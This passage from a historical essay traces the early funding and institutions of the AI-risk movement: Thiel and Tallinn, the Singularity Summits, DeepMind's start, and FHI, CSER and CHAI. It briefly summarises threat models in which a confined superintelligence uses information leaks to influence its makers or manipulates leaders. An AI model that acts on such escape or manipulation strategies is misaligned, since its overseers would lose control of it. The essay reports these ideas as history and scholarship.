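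The institute had depended on a few donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, according to *SIAI* (2011), a LessWrong post based on the institute's tax filings. Its author, who was deciding whether to donate, had expected to find many small gifts from enthusiasts. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, a list last updated in April 2026, credits the Thiel Foundation with a total of $1,627,000, and the support lasted until 2015. The total is about a tenth of what MIRI eventually received from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell, but Thiel's money came years earlier, when the institute had few other sources of funding.

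Thiel's name was also useful to the institute. In April 2006, *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, a post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, stressed the cachet that Thiel brought "in monied circles", where people thought he had an excellent sense of what to invest in. Forbes (2009), covering one of the institute's conferences, described him as a venture capitalist who had given the organisers more than $100,000. This gave readers who had never heard of Yudkowsky a reason to take the event seriously. However, the blogger already sympathised with the institute, and it is not known how many donors followed Thiel's lead.

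In December 2010 Thiel introduced the Singularity Institute to other possible donors. He invited wealthy guests to a dinner in San Francisco where it presented its plans alongside several other unconventional non-profits, including the SENS Foundation, which wanted to repair the bodily damage of ageing, and the Seasteading Institute, which wanted to build self-governing settlements at sea. Thiel was asking his guests to fund breakthroughs that ordinary philanthropy neglected. Among these groups, the Singularity Institute looked like one more organisation trying to bring the future closer, and a guest could have donated without thinking that AI was dangerous.

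### The Summits

The institute, Thiel and Ray Kurzweil founded the Singularity Summit in 2006, and the institute ran it every year until 2012. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and admission was free. The hosts were Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which teaches about minds and computers, and its Center for the Study of Language and Information. When Fight Aging! called the institute the principal driving force behind the event, Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director at the time, wrote in to say that this was only partly accurate and that it was "a Stanford event". That may have been formally correct, but it also suited a small non-profit to put a famous university's name ahead of its own.

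The Stanford hosts were careful about what they endorsed. In a statement that appeared in Boing Boing's *Singularity Summit at Stanford this Saturday* (2006), they called the singularity scenario "a controversial idea" that the meeting would help people understand. In the press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, Todd Davies of the Symbolic Systems Program said that some people welcomed the Singularity while others thought it unlikely, or even dangerous and undesirable.

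The speakers did not agree with one another either. Kurzweil predicted in the same release that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, conversing well enough to be taken for people. He also expected civilisation to be billions of times more intelligent by the 2040s. Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, used his talk to attack Kurzweil's forecast that people would upload their minds to computers. He illustrated the attack with his own cartoons, according to an attendee's blog post, *short attention span theater* (2006). Bostrom spoke about existential risk and Yudkowsky about the intelligence explosion.

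Later Summits attracted more eminent speakers. The table gives two from each year's programme, as listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit*.

| Year | Place | Two of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Stanford | Douglas Hofstadter, cognitive scientist; Sebastian Thrun, roboticist |
| 2007 | San Francisco | Peter Norvig, AI researcher; Rodney Brooks, roboticist |
| 2008 | San Jose | Cynthia Breazeal, roboticist; Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer |
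| 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, philosopher; Stephen Wolfram, creator of Mathematica |
| 2010 | San Francisco | Terry Sejnowski, neuroscientist; Irene Pepperberg, who studies parrots' intelligence |
| 2011 | New York | Christof Koch, neuroscientist; Max Tegmark, physicist |
| 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman, psychologist and Nobel laureate; Steven Pinker, psychologist |

At first the institute and its backers paid for the event. The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, and a news story reposted by Chess Daily News called Thiel a principal backer. Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes the opening party, which Thiel gave at his San Francisco townhouse for perhaps 100 guests from the technology world. About 600 people attended the meeting, according to Bailey (2007), *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*. From 2008 the institute charged for admission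 and took sponsorship. A weekend ticket in New York in 2009 cost $498, and more than 800 people came. By 2010 the Summit made a small surplus, so it brought the institute publicity and introductions to rich and learned people at no net cost.

Sharing a stage with professors made the institute's staff look like their peers. Yudkowsky's place on the same programme as Norvig in 2007 and Chalmers in 2009 did not mean that the field accepted him or that the famous speakers shared the institute's concern, though the audience might have supposed so. Thrun's 2006 talk was about self-driving cars, and three years later he was a member of the sceptical AAAI panel. MIRI lists 21 talks and panels for 2010, most of which would have suited any other technology conference. Their subjects ranged from parrots to wound healing in mice. Only one title mentions friendly AI, and none mentions danger.

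Attending a summit, like speaking at one, did not necessarily mean endorsing the institute. In June 2010 Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he would attend that year's meeting, and he encouraged interested readers to consider going too. In the same post, he said he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors. He wanted to learn more about AI and thought it was a shame that many people laughed off serious discussion of its risks.

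The Summits may still have done what their organisers hoped. *SIAI* argued that favourable coverage in *Popular Science*, the *Guardian* and *TIME* made strange ideas more familiar, so that experts who feared social condemnation would be more willing to work on them. It offered no evidence that any expert had changed course, and conceded that a conference's success is hard to evaluate because many of the benefits come later.

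On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a school for technology enthusiasts that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced that it had bought the Summit. Joshua Fox, a supporter of the institute, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit had always been off-topic. In November the institute had held its first week-long workshop on logic, probability and reflection. In April 2013 Luke Muehlhauser announced that the institute, now called MIRI, would do less public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of friendly AI. It held several more workshops that year. By then it had donors and academic contacts of its own and no longer needed the Summit. Singularity University did not keep the old format, but some of it survived in EA Global, the conference of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. Amy Willey Labenz, who had produced the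 last three Summits, organised EA Global in some years.

### From a talk to a journal

David Chalmers provides the clearest case of a Summit talk becoming academic research. Chalmers, an Australian philosopher, is best known for naming the "hard problem" of consciousness, the question of why brain activity comes with experience. He had done his doctorate in Hofstadter's AI research group, and the invitation to the 2009 Summit prompted him to work on the subject again. He spoke there on "Simulation and the singularity", and in 2010 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published his long article, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis".

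Chalmers turned Good's old idea into an argument whose premises critics could dispute one at a time. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for a superintelligence.

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

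"Before long" meant within centuries and "soon" within decades. Each premise was also conditional on "absent defeaters", which covers wars, disasters and decisions not to build such machines. Chalmers argued for the first premise that evolution had produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to do it too, and that a computer could in principle emulate a brain. He argued for the second that people would probably build AI by a method they could improve, such as programming, unlike human reproduction.

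The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, which holds that a more intelligent machine is better at designing machines by at least the same proportion. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the first designer. Chalmers knew that diminishing returns could stop the process, but thought it more likely that something would keep people or machines from using abilities they had.

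Chalmers then asked how people could make such a machine safe. One proposal was to build it inside a simulated world and let no information in or out. He thought complete isolation would make the machine useless, because its makers could learn nothing from it. Once they observed it, information would leak out, and a superintelligence might find a way to use that leak to influence them.

In 2012 the journal published a symposium of 26 contributions on the article, including ones by the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, followed by Chalmers's reply. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that minds would become far more capable, but thought this followed from ordinary historical trends and that the conflicts Chalmers foresaw were much like older ones between generations. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy described ways to confine a dangerous machine. Carl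 Shulman, of the Singularity Institute, and Bostrom examined the argument from evolution. Any creatures able to ask how hard intelligence was to evolve will find that it evolved on their planet, even if it almost never did elsewhere. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence is easy to produce.

This was much closer to what Karnofsky wanted than a list of famous speakers was. Critics could respond to a published argument, and Chalmers replied to them. The institute's staff had wanted to publish in journals, and Shulman now had a paper in the same symposium as Dennett. However, the discussion was less independent of the Summits than it looked, since at least six contributors, including Hanson, Kurzweil and Bostrom, had spoken at one. The journal also specialised in consciousness, and few machine-learning researchers would have come across it. Chalmers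 had said that the subject deserved more academic attention, which did not amount to endorsing the institute.

### The meeting that helped to fund DeepMind

At the 2010 Summit, Demis Hassabis, a British neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, gave a talk on how studying the brain could help people build general AI. His opening slide had a small "DeepMind" logo, which was the first public mention of the company he was starting with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, according to the magazine feature *DeepMind and Google*. Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation to speak, mainly because he wanted a minute with Thiel.

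Legg, who also spoke that year, had brought Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky then introduced both men to Thiel, according to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review*, which draws on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*. At a party at Thiel's home, Hassabis talked about chess instead of his company. He said the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, although the two pieces have the same nominal value. Thiel, a keen player, agreed to meet the founders the next day. He eventually invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider, which cites *The New York Times*. That is more than his foundation gave the institute in ten years.

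Yudkowsky may have had a reason to help, since Legg took the danger seriously. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. An advocate who thought somebody would build general AI anyway might well have preferred Legg's company to do it. But the company also made competition more likely. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 partly as a counterweight to them. People who feared a careless rush to build general AI had supplied the stage and the introduction for one of the first companies in the race. The Summit was probably not essential to any of this, though, since a founder as determined as Hassabis might have found the money elsewhere.

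Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because so few people believed in it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to another *Book review* of Mallaby's history, on LessWrong. A preference for unpopular bets would also explain his giving to the Singularity Institute.

### Tallinn as donor, broker and investor

Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind, but he had become interested in AI through the advocates. He was an Estonian programmer who had helped create the file-sharing service Kazaa and then Skype, which made him rich. He was looking for something else to do when he came across Yudkowsky's essays online, and he arranged to meet Yudkowsky. From December 2010, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000. Five months later he answered Karnofsky's questions about the institute.

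Kahn (2020), in *He’s worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, reports instead that investing in DeepMind first made Tallinn worry about superhuman AI. The dates make this doubtful. Tallinn wrote in a LessWrong comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel* that he had missed the company's first funding round. His fund joined the second and third and ended up with about 1% of the shares. He was already donating to the institute by the time of the first round, and in May 2011 he told Karnofsky that he had first heard of the problem there. Tallinn therefore believed in the danger before he invested, though DeepMind may have made it seem closer.

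Tallinn gave money and also connected people who would not otherwise have met. He spoke at the 2011 and 2012 Summits, helped found CSER at Cambridge and FLI in Massachusetts, and donated to Bostrom's institute at Oxford. He had two advantages that the institute's own staff lacked. As a programmer who had helped build Skype, he could talk to engineers and investors as a peer, and professors had reason to listen to him because he could pay for a research centre.

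Tallinn kept investing in AI companies, which gave him a financial stake in the technology he warned about. In 2021 he led the first large funding round of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, had doubted the institute's ideas on the 2011 call. He also held just under 9% of Faculty, a London company that builds machine-learning systems for businesses and governments. In 2018 and 2020 he donated cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty for research on making present-day AI fair, private, robust and explainable. He told Kahn that a system people can understand would also be safer to deploy if it became smarter than they are.

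Outsiders can learn more from that gift than from most because Tallinn explained its purpose. Without his explanation, it could have looked like a favour to a company in which he held shares, or a sign that he had stopped worrying about superintelligence.

### Thiel's reversal

Thiel said less about his reasons, and what he did say leaned towards progress. In 2007 he told a reporter that inventions could serve good or evil, and that AI might bring an Orwellian state or a more accountable and transparent world. Both outcomes depend on how people use the technology, whereas Yudkowsky worried about what it might do by itself. According to an account in The New Atlantis, Thiel said on a panel with Yudkowsky at the 2009 Summit that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". This seems to be the closest he came to the institute's language,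 though the account doesn't make clear what he thought the world needed saving from.

After his book *Zero to One* came out in 2014, someone at a lecture asked Thiel whether he was as afraid of AI as Musk was. Thiel answered that he was "super pro-technology in all its forms" and compared the arrival of general AI to aliens landing. The LessWrong post that transcribed the exchange, *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, says he accepted that there was a problem but thought it was very distant. His foundation's support for MIRI ended the following year. In early 2023, Thiel remembered the Singularity Institute as a group that had wanted to speed technology up, with a little care. By 2015, he said, its people seemed to have lost interest in pushing AI forward and turned into something like Luddites.

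Thiel's memory has some basis. When he made his first matching offer in 2005, the institute still officially aimed to build a friendly AI itself. From 2007 its stated purpose was to develop safe general AI and support research on it. A donor who wanted such an AI built could give to the institute in good conscience. Yudkowsky had already begun to warn of the danger, but he did not call for an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence until much later. The two men never held quite the same position, and their views later moved in opposite directions.

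By 2025 Thiel was an open opponent. In a private lecture in San Francisco on 15 September, the first of four on the Antichrist, he said that the Antichrist would have been an evil scientist in earlier centuries but in the twenty-first would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* took the remark from recordings obtained by *The Washington Post* and pointed out that Thiel had helped to launch Yudkowsky's career. Thiel was describing a type of person. Reason (2025), which also acquired recordings of the lectures, reported that he never said who the Antichrist was and mainly feared a one-world state.

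Thiel repeated the theme in Paris and Rome in 2026. That autumn he told an audience in Nashville that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*). The month before, Amodei had called on the industry to slow the growth of AI's abilities so that safety work could catch up. In 2011 Thiel had been the institute's biggest donor and Amodei one of its doubters, so the earlier position of each man was a misleading guide to where he would stand in 2026.

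By 2012, Karnofsky suspected that Thiel disagreed with the institute's specific views. Thiel's later statements, including his comparison of Yudkowsky to the Antichrist, make that more likely, though a change of mind does not prove that his earlier support was insincere. Tallinn continued to fund the work. On MIRI's list of donors, the Thiel Foundation's total and the total under Tallinn's own name differ by only $4,447, so an outsider could not have told from the sums alone which donor shared the institute's fears.

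## University institutes as homes for AI risk research

Thiel and Tallinn gave the advocates money and introductions, but the advocates needed universities for academic standing. When a donor pays for a university institute, the university lends it a name that people already trust. Publishers, journalists and members of parliament are then more willing to listen to its staff, and their attention helps the institute win its next grant.

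At Oxford, academics from outside Bostrom's institute sat on the panels that appointed its researchers, so the Oxford name shows that other academics once thought these researchers competent. But a researcher there did not need the university's agreement to say that AI could wipe out humanity. Newspaper readers can easily mistake a university's hosting of an institute for an endorsement of its views.

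Private money matters most when an institute is starting. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg 2024), the final report by the institute (FHI) itself, points out that academic funders prefer work that already has prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline. FHI started with none of these, so it needed a donor who didn't require them, as did the later centres at Cambridge and Berkeley.

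| | FHI, Oxford | CSER, Cambridge | Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2005 | 2012 | 2016 |
| Founders | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | Huw Price, philosopher; Martin Rees, astronomer; Jaan Tallinn, programmer | Stuart Russell, AI researcher |
| Early money | £1.3 million from James Martin's school at Oxford, 2006–2012 | Templeton World Charity Foundation grant, 2015 | $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy over five years |
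| What the name helped with | A university-press book, conferences, invitations to parliament | A respectful hearing for topics with a poor reputation | A place for safety research within mainstream AI |
| What came with it | Papers that other academics would recognise, and a faculty's rules on hiring and money | Pressure to show results that a department could claim | The ordinary work of a computer science department |

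### Oxford and James Martin's gift

James Martin made a fortune in information technology and wrote more than 100 books, many of them about the future. Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher, that Martin planned to fund research on the future, and made his case to the university's fundraisers. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* repeats a story that Oxford then seated the two men together at a dinner for donors, though Bostrom no longer remembers the details. In 2005 Martin gave more than £70 million, the largest gift in the university's history at the time. FHI's share up to 2012 was less than 2% of that. Martin also spoke up for the institute whenever he visited Oxford.

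Bostrom wanted to give clever people time to think. His staff did no teaching, and he tried to spare them other academic chores. He only partly succeeded in the early years. FHI's three other salaried researchers felt strong pressure to write papers that were "academically legible", as Sandberg puts it, and they did some work mainly to bring in money. A European Union project on human enhancement took up much of the first few years. Between 2013 and 2016 the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million, about a fifth of FHI's funding up to 2016, for research on whether insurers were all relying on the same flawed models of catastrophe. Sandberg calls the insurance research useful but not a natural fit.

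Sandberg quotes an online comment from the time in which someone at FHI complained that the institute had to chase academic grants because it had too little unrestricted money. The commenter added that private donors might then hold the less relevant work against it. From November 2005 to July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers and 43 other articles and book chapters.

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008, helped the advocates more than any other book in this period. Bostrom edited it with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Rees wrote the foreword, and the contributors included the judge Richard Posner and the Nobel laureate physicist Frank Wilczek. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI and another on the biases that distort people's judgement of large risks. He also spoke at FHI's conference on the subject that year. People who read the book for its chapters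 on asteroids or nuclear war would have found his argument about AI in the same Oxford volume.

An edited book is a weaker test than a journal, however, because the editors choose the contributors, and Bostrom already shared Yudkowsky's concern. The press's decision to publish the volume was not a judgment that Yudkowsky was right. He did gain a publication that professors could cite without embarrassment. He and Bostrom later wrote a chapter together for a Cambridge University Press handbook on AI.

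FHI could also bring AI researchers to Oxford. It held its first conference on AI in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke, and Bostrom passed round an early draft of what became *Superintelligence*. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. People who built AI systems doubted that the subject contained any real science, so FHI's staff began to submit papers to the field's own conferences, where those people would be the referees. This addressed their doubts much better than another famous person's endorsement would have.

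FHI's funding grew after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The European Research Council awarded it €2 million, and Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The 2018 sum was about three times what FHI had received from Martin's school, Amlin and private donors combined in its first decade. At its peak the institute had about 40 staff. Eight of its people were invited to speak to the British parliament, and Bostrom addressed a United Nations meeting in 2015. It is hard to separate the effect of Oxford's name from that of the institute's work, since FHI always had both.

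### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn and asked what he was working on. Tallinn said he thought he was as likely to die in an accident involving AI as from heart disease or cancer. Tallinn's record at Skype persuaded Price to listen. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that he had heard of the intelligence explosion before but had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone someone with his "feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

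Price was about to move to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. He already knew Martin Rees, then master of Trinity College and a former president of the Royal Society, and thought he could be "a kind of catalyst" between Rees and Tallinn. He took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity, where colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with their grandchildren. Price acted as a broker, much as Tallinn did elsewhere, and needed only one taxi ride and a few dinners to connect him with Rees.

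The founders openly wanted to draw on Cambridge's prestige. In the university's announcement, Price asked what better place there could be to give these issues "the prominence and academic respectability that they deserve". CSER still describes its founders' aim as steering a small part of Cambridge's resources, and of "the reputation built on its past and present scientific pre-eminence", towards humanity's long-term future. Stephen Hawking joined the advisory panel.

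CSER's founders, advisers and Cambridge affiliation were enough to attract the press long before its research was under way. The founders set up the centre in November 2012, but its first postdoctoral researchers did not start until September 2015, the year it won its grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. When the founders gave their first public lecture, the centre had hardly any studies of its own. The South China Morning Post began its report on the lecture with supercomputers destroying their makers and a man-made virus wiping out life on Earth. It conceded that these might sound like Hollywood plots, but told readers that the founders of a new centre at Cambridge University considered them real and worth serious study.

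Once it had money, CSER studied reputation itself. One of the five parts of the Templeton project examined whether scientists' dislike of unconventional views could delay the discovery of a serious danger. In 2017 the centre held a workshop on this at Trinity College. Price recalls that the speakers included researchers the organisers called their mavericks, who felt that their work in fields such as AI risk, nanotechnology risk and geoengineering had met with reputational problems. The organisers asked whether they could "engineer a Maverick Room", a place where such people could speak without being cast out.

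Cambridge wanted to benefit from CSER in return. British universities must periodically show in a national assessment that their research is good and has had effects outside academia, and the results help decide their funding. For the 2021 round, Cambridge's philosophers submitted CSER as one of their successes. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, which makes the case, credits the centre with creating a parliamentary group on future generations and quotes the group's coordinator saying that it would not exist without CSER's research. It also states, as a philosophy department would need to, that philosophers' research had made all the listed effects possible, including an economist's conversation with the Pope about climate change.

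The document was written to win marks, so it is poor evidence of influence. For instance, it claims that CSER inspired the Finnish government to commission a report on existential risk. Sandberg traces the same report to a workshop that Finland's foreign ministry ran with the Global Priorities Project, a collaboration involving FHI. Both accounts could be true, but someone who read only one would give one university too much credit. CSER's role in creating the parliamentary group is better supported, because the centre's researchers set the group up with members of parliament and ran its secretariat for the first year.

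### Russell and the Berkeley centre

Stuart Russell was an established AI researcher before he became an advocate for work on AI risk. The first edition of his textbook with Peter Norvig, published in 1995, included a short section on what would happen if AI succeeded. In September 2013, he gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in Oxford. He also became one of CSER's advisers. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) describes him as an increasingly strong advocate of AI safety research.

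Russell launched CHAI that August, as CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016) records. The centre mainly studied how a machine could learn what people want. In one method, inverse reinforcement learning, a programmer doesn't give the machine a goal as usual. Instead, the machine watches people's actions and tries to work out which goals would explain them. This bears directly on Bostrom's paperclip factory, where the trouble starts when somebody writes down the wrong goal. The method is difficult because people are inconsistent and often fail to do what they want, so a machine that took every mistake for a preference would learn the wrong goals.

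Open Philanthropy (2016) funded the centre because it hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety research an accepted part of machine learning and draw more people into it. It had the impression that successful attempts to build a new field very commonly included funding academic centres. It also chose the centre because of Russell, who had a good reputation throughout the field and seemed more focused on AI risk than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. This shows how few academics of his rank had taken up the cause by 2016.

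Russell also had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a centre without much more. He estimated that CHAI could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant of about $1.1 million a year made the launch possible but could not have paid for the whole plan.

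Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's own technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The funder thought failure as likely as success even though a single friendly adviser could satisfy the reputation condition.

Journalists treated Berkeley's name as news in itself. The university had agreed to house a group of professors who would study how machines learn human preferences, but Carmichael's *How UC Berkeley's New Center Could Prevent a Military A.I. Apocalypse* opened by saying that Berkeley had joined "a growing list of reputable institutions" trying to stop malevolent AI from destroying humanity.

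### What the founders could vouch for

People had good but different reasons to respect Price, Rees, Tallinn and Russell. Price could judge an argument. In his 2013 essay he argued that human intelligence evolved under tight limits, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy the body can supply. Machines face different limits, so he saw no reason to expect them to stop at the human level. He challenged anyone who thinks machines will never reach that level to say where they will stop, whether at the level of fish or of early mammals, and what biology did next that no machine could do.

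This is a good challenge to someone who thinks human-level AI is impossible. It does not show that such a machine will arrive soon or do harm, and Price did not claim that it did. He said he was no great expert on AI and had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn had been in the taxi. But he saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through the change in good shape, and he thought this was reason enough to study it.

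Rees had the greatest public standing of the four and the least to say about AI. His knowledge of astronomy helped him judge the risk from asteroids, and years of thinking about global disasters had given him a broad view of other risks. But in an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, CSER's executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, named Rees as the adviser especially worried about biological weapons and accidents, and named Price, Tallinn and Russell as the ones worried about losing control of AI. Rees's support was good evidence that a sensible scientist thought technological dangers were neglected, but it was not an endorsement of Yudkowsky's argument.

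Tallinn was hard to dismiss as a dreamer because he knew how people write and sell software, but Skype was not an AI company. Only Russell could say from his own research that specifying a machine's goals was a technical problem and that there were ways to work on it. He could also make this case to colleagues who had no reason to defer to a philosopher or an astronomer. One of the senior researchers who joined CHAI was Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that reported "overall skepticism" in 2009. Selman may still have doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, since a sceptic can also want machines to understand human preferences, but his joining shows that Russell had made the work respectable to a senior researcher who could easily have declined.

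### How FHI lost its home

By 2018 FHI was larger than the Faculty of Philosophy that housed it and attracted more money. It employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers. Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". When FHI depended on academic grants, it needed to produce some of those papers. Open Philanthropy's money came with fewer obligations, so FHI had less reason to please academics just as it was creating more work for the faculty's administrators.

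The two sides also worked at different speeds. Bostrom wanted to hire quickly and collaborate with companies and charities. He thought the faculty hired as if it were replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years. FHI's staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. That was how many it had taken to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Early in the pandemic, an FHI researcher, Jan Kulveit, ran a project forecasting the spread of Covid-19 and had an offer of money to extend it worldwide. The university's procedures made the offer too difficult to accept, partly because he would have used the money to hire outside programmers.

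In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from raising funds and, late in the year, from hiring. The hiring freeze shocked the staff, and every former member Ough interviewed believed such measures were meant to throttle the institute. Sandberg also gives a more mundane cause, the faculty's limited capacity to handle recruitment. Much of the £13.3 million grant, the largest donation in the faculty's history when it arrived, remained unspent.

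FHI then asked Open Philanthropy to press its case with Oxford's vice-chancellor and ask for more autonomy. According to the staff, the appeal was poorly received. A university might understandably resent a donor's advice on how to run one of its departments, and FHI had also bypassed the faculty that housed it.

Some of the harshest accounts of FHI's conduct come from people who had worked there. Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator before he ran CSER, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The offences were small. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without filling in risk assessments, and once left the faculty paying the monthly charges on a guest's forgotten SIM card. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's ideas but wrote that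 Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt, and Bostrom thought it set the institute back by about a year. Sandberg, who was loyal to FHI to the end, also concluded that it had not put enough effort into university politics.

Ough (2025) reports in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Carla Cremer, a former FHI scholar, said a good part of the institute's research was of low quality and might even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. She objected to treating dangers such as AI and pandemics separately, when the same institutions and incentives might be producing several of them at once. FHI usually answered that a small institute could do little about such deep causes. Cremer also called Bostrom's leadership autocratic, and thought his stubbornness suited a philosopher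 better than the head of an institute in a political environment.

Two scandals followed. In 2022 FHI's staff and many others from their building travelled to the Bahamas, where the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was planning to give large sums to causes like theirs. His business collapsed that autumn and turned out to be a fraud. In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a 1996 email in which he had claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contact with his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university later said the email had played no part in its decision to close the institute.

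The faculty announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Oxford told Bostrom that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In its public statement, the university explained the closure only by saying that it regularly considered "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had made the decision after doing so. It also recognised FHI's "important contribution to this emerging field" and said it expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement, so nearly everything known about the quarrel comes from FHI's side.

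There is some indirect evidence about the faculty's motives. When FHI closed, the Global Priorities Institute, which had similar interests and many of the same supporters, was still open in the same faculty. Within four months, Oxford announced a laboratory there for big-picture thinking about AI, with entirely new staff. The faculty evidently did not object to the subject, or to effective altruists as such. But the Global Priorities Institute's research was more conventional, so its survival can't show whether the faculty objected mainly to FHI's ideas or to how it handled paperwork.

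When the institute's staff listed threats to it in 2019, many suggested some form of administrative obstruction. They later discussed joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university altogether, but hesitated to give up the Oxford name. Their colleagues in AI governance left in 2021 and set up an independent organisation, which prospered. By then the field had its own funders and reputation, and the Oxford name, which had been so valuable in 2005, may no longer have justified the time spent on university administration.

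The centres at Cambridge and Berkeley outlived FHI. CSER has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity since 2023, alongside other groups that study AI, and a March 2026 copy of its Wikipedia entry, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, still lists it as a working research centre on threats from present and future technology. CHAI was also still open at Berkeley in 2026, although the newest progress report on its website covers the year to May 2023. CHAI may have had the safer design, because its founder and his main collaborators were professors, at Berkeley and elsewhere, in subjects close to its own. FHI's researchers worked on two- or three-year contracts in a faculty to which most of them did not otherwise belong, and FHI could not continue once the faculty stopped renewing those contracts.

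## The book and the famous names of 2014

Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge gave the advocates somewhere to work, but in early 2014 most newspaper readers had never come across their argument. Over the next nine months, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates each publicly warned about AI, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. They drew a good deal on one another and on the advocates, although someone following the news could have concluded that several brilliant people had noticed the same danger independently.

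### From Hawking's article to Gates's answer

In April 2014, Hawking and three other scientists, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, wrote a short article prompted by *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer. The article was online by 22 April, when the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* quoted it. The four argued that no law of physics stops a machine from outperforming the human brain at computation, and that such a machine could keep improving its own design, as Good had realised in 1965. They added that it might manipulate leaders and develop weapons nobody could understand. They criticised humanity for responding to AI more or less as if aliens had announced that they would arrive in a few decades and people had simply promised to leave the lights on.

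Russell was the only AI researcher among them. Hawking and Wilczek were theoretical physicists, and Tegmark was a cosmologist. But The Independent's *Stephen Hawking*, the version published on 1 May, had only Hawking's name in its headline. By October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* called it Hawking's essay. This is an example of Merton's Matthew effect, because the most famous author got the credit while the one who knew most about AI was overlooked.

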